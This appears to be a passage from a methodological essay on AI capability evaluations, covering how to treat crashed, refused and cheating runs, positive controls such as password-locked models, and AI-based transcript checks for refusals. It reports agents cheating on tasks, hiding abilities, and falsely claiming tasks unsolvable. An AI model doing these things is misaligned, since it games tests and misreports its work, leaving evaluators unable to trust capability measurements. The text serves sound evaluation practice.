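METR promised to give any revision of its guidelines an explicit version number. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) still cites them as version 0.1, so METR has apparently not replaced them. Its practice has changed, however.

In November 2025, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had found seven tasks that were ambiguous or needed tools the agent didn't have. It kept them in its main estimate and reported separately that the horizon without them was 3 hours 28 minutes. It called this exclusion "highly biased" because it had looked for faults only in failed runs. Removing the tasks raised the older GPT-5's horizon by the same proportion, about 28%, so the faults made both models look less capable without changing the comparison between them.

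METR also counted 14 runs as failures because the model had cheated, which reduced the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. This seems to conflict with the rule against lowering the score, but METR says it checked the runs by hand and the cheating was unambiguous. The exception is reasonable if the evaluator also reports the higher figure, as METR did.

Counting cheating as success and removing the seven tasks gave an estimate of about 5 hours 15 minutes, with a confidence interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR considered even this result far from concerning. Like the failure value of g, this check tests whether the conclusion holds under the least favourable scoring.

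But METR's conclusion also rested on a projection of how capable OpenAI's models might become within six months. Starting from its main estimate, METR projected a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, and it argued that the risk would be low for horizons of up to 20 hours. If the projection rises in proportion to its starting point, the higher estimate gives about 26 hours, which is above that limit. A complete check would have repeated the projection with the less favourable scoring.

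In its later test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) published a result for each way of scoring the cheating runs. This is more useful for an absence claim than a single corrected score, because readers can see how much the result depends on the correction.

### Rerun rules with other purposes

Researchers asking different questions have good reasons to treat crashes differently. Zhu and Wang study how the language of a question and the language a model reasons in affect accuracy and cost. They explicitly use intention-to-treat analysis, so if they tell a model to reason in Thai and it switches to English, they still count the run as a Thai one.

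They will count every outcome except a verified correct answer as a failure, including refusals, timeouts and crashes. They will never rerun a crash to improve a result, and they allow one replacement only if a fault unrelated to the assigned language stopped the request before the system started processing it.

This rule suits Zhu and Wang's question. The same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so the choice of language could itself cause timeouts and memory failures, which users would also experience. Rerunning the failures would hide part of the effect they want to measure. In a test for a dangerous capability, the same rule would set g to zero for almost every invalid run.

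Agarwal and Jain want to know how reliably an agent delivers finished work, so they also count timeouts as failures. They replace an attempt only if it ended before the agent had a fair chance. In one experiment, they compared five conditions on 30 tasks in two rounds, but limits on requests to the model spoiled most of the second round. Before repeating any attempts, they decided to keep every original attempt that had been fair and otherwise use the first fair repeat. When the connection to the model failed repeatedly on one task, they counted that as a failure.

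Agarwal and Jain fixed the rule in advance, which prevented them from choosing the results they liked. That matters because both are co-founders of the company that develops the software they were testing. But the rule couldn't restore the original design. In the second round, the condition without reminders kept 25 of its 30 original attempts, while the other four kept none. Agarwal and Jain had randomised the order of the conditions, but most of the runs they compared now came from different times. If the provider changed the model in between, the change could look like an effect of the reminders.

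An evaluator who claims that a capability is absent can likewise set the rule for replacing runs in advance. That rule would have to be broader and cover refusals. It would also have to cover timeouts if an attacker would have more time than the test allows.

### A model that ought to succeed

A count of invalid runs leaves out runs whose faults nobody noticed. For example, a grader may reject correct answers without producing an error message. To find such faults, the evaluator can run a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the capability, on the same tasks with the same tools and grader. If the reference model also fails, a score of zero for the new model is not evidence of inability.

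Non-inferiority trials have the same requirement. Two drugs can look equally good in a trial that could not have told a good drug from a bad one, for instance because nearly all the patients would have recovered untreated. Regulators call a trial's ability to detect a real difference "assay sensitivity".

METR's guidelines recommend trying the whole procedure on a reference model. They also suggest using a password-locked model, which is trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If evaluators who don't know the password can't bring out the ability, their procedure could also miss a hidden ability in another model.

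A control needs only a few runs. If the reference model normally solves a task 80% of the time, it will fail three runs in a row less than 1% of the time, so three failures are a strong sign that something is wrong with the task.

The control can detect only faults that also affect the reference model, so it can't show whether the new model refuses more often or works badly with the scaffold. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and estimated a horizon of less than an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's usual scaffold. The two tests used somewhat different tasks, but an evaluator who had used only the Codex scaffold could have badly underestimated the model.

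There may also be no reference model, because the most worrying capabilities are those that no model is known to have. A human expert working with the same tools can then serve as the control. A prepared solution takes less work but is a weaker control, because its author may know exactly what the grader expects, and a grader that accepts it may still reject other valid solutions.

METR also checked the longest horizon its tasks could measure. It took the best result any agent had achieved on each task and scored these results as if they came from one agent. This gave a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven faulty tasks. Both figures are too high, because METR chose the luckiest agent for each task after seeing the results, and some runs may have involved cheating. They still suggest that the tasks could have measured a stronger model than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

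### Finding invalid runs in transcripts

Evaluators increasingly use AI models to search transcripts, because agents work for longer and produce more text than people can read. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes these search tools as a way to find more of the faults that distort measurements. CAISI also contributed to the guide by Dubois and colleagues, which explains how to build and test such a tool.

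Their example is a test with ten runs at each of 40 Cybench challenges, in which a model scored unexpectedly low. They read some of the transcripts and found that the agent had called certain steps too dangerous or had stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few of these cases but missed refusals in other wording. They then wrote instructions for an AI model to sort each transcript into one of four categories:

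- no refusal, where the agent makes an earnest attempt
- partial refusal, where it objects but makes real progress
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without saying so
- critical refusal, where it refuses persistently and never attempts the task

The model had to read whole transcripts, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials, the model sometimes started solving the hacking challenge instead of classifying the transcript, so Dubois and colleagues made the instructions clearer.

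To validate such a check, people label a sample of transcripts and compare their labels with the model's. Dubois and colleagues recommend a sample that covers every category, both passes and failures, and uncertain cases. The sample should also include transcripts that the check did not flag, because any refusals it missed will be among them. Ideally, the labelers don't see the model's labels beforehand.

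In the paper's own validation on 400 samples, the check scored 0.998 out of 1 on F1, a measure that falls when a check misses refusals or raises false alarms. It chose the correct category out of the four 99.0% of the time. The paper names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 when describing this step, so it is unclear which model achieved these figures.

The definitions could still be wrong despite the near-perfect agreement. When Dubois and colleagues reviewed the results, they noticed that some models abandoned tasks by claiming they were unsolvable, so they widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this. An evaluator who changes a definition should validate the check again, preferably on new transcripts, because the old ones have already influenced the wording. Dubois and colleagues labelled a quarter of their data, but they say that nobody yet knows how large such a sample should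 be.

They also removed incomplete runs before looking for refusals. That is convenient for that purpose, but an evaluator has to count incomplete runs before removing them, because they include the crashes.

Evaluators still need to review runs by hand when an automated check raises many false alarms. METR used GPT-5 to look for cheating in 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. GPT-5 flagged 27 runs, and METR confirmed 14 by hand. The same check had caught 95% of known cases of cheating by other models, which suggests it missed few here, unless this model cheats in ways that are harder to recognise.

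### One evaluation with every check

For example, an evaluator might want to claim that a model's average success rate on 20 hacking tasks is below 10%, and plan to run each task ten times. Before testing the model, the evaluator would write down the 10% margin, the definition of each outcome and the rule for repeating runs.

A reference model then tries each task three times. It usually solves every task, but here it fails all three runs on two of them. The evaluator finds that the graders for those two tasks reject valid answers, and fixes the graders. This control takes 60 runs, plus a few more to test the fixes.

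The new model succeeds in four of its 200 runs. If all the other runs were fair attempts, the upper bound on its success rate would be 4.5%, and the claim would pass easily. But error records show six crashes, four tool faults and six timeouts, and an AI check of the transcripts finds 24 refusals. With these 40 invalid runs, the claim fails if g, the share of them that would have succeeded as fair attempts, exceeds 27%. If all 40 would have succeeded, the success rate would be 22%, which is too high to support the claim.

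The evaluator therefore follows the plan for repeats. They restart the crashed runs from the same state, continue the runs with tool faults after a repair, and give the timed-out runs more time. They repeat the refused runs with a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Six of the 40 succeed, so the estimate of g is 15%. There are now ten successes in 200 runs, and the upper bound is 8.3%. Two more successes would still leave the bound below 10%, but three would not.

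The evaluator therefore needs to know whether the check missed any refusals. They read a random 60 of the 156 transcripts classed as valid failures and find no refusals, but as many as six could still be among the other 96. If all six runs would otherwise have succeeded, the bound would be 11.9% and the claim would fail. The evaluator reads the remaining transcripts and finds two soft refusals, but the refusal-free version also fails both runs. The evaluator should also read the transcripts of the four original successes, in case the model cheated.

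| Outcome of the planned run | Runs | What the evaluator did | Successes after the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 4 | Read the transcripts for cheating and found none | 4 |
| Valid failure | 154 | Read the transcripts | 0 |
| Refusal | 26 | Repeated with a refusal-free version | 5 |
| Crash | 6 | Repeated from the same starting state | 0 |
| Tool fault | 4 | Repaired the tool and continued | 0 |
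| Timeout | 6 | Continued with more time | 1 |
| Excluded | 0 | – | – |
| Total | 200 | 42 runs repeated or continued | 10 |

The claim passes for the average over these 20 tasks. It would be much weaker as a claim about hacking in general, because 20 tasks are a small sample. The average could also hide a task that the model can often do. Suppose all five successes among the refusals came from a single task, which the original model had refused in all ten attempts. The evaluator would then have to report that the model can probably do that task about half the time once somebody removes its refusals, even though its average is below the margin.
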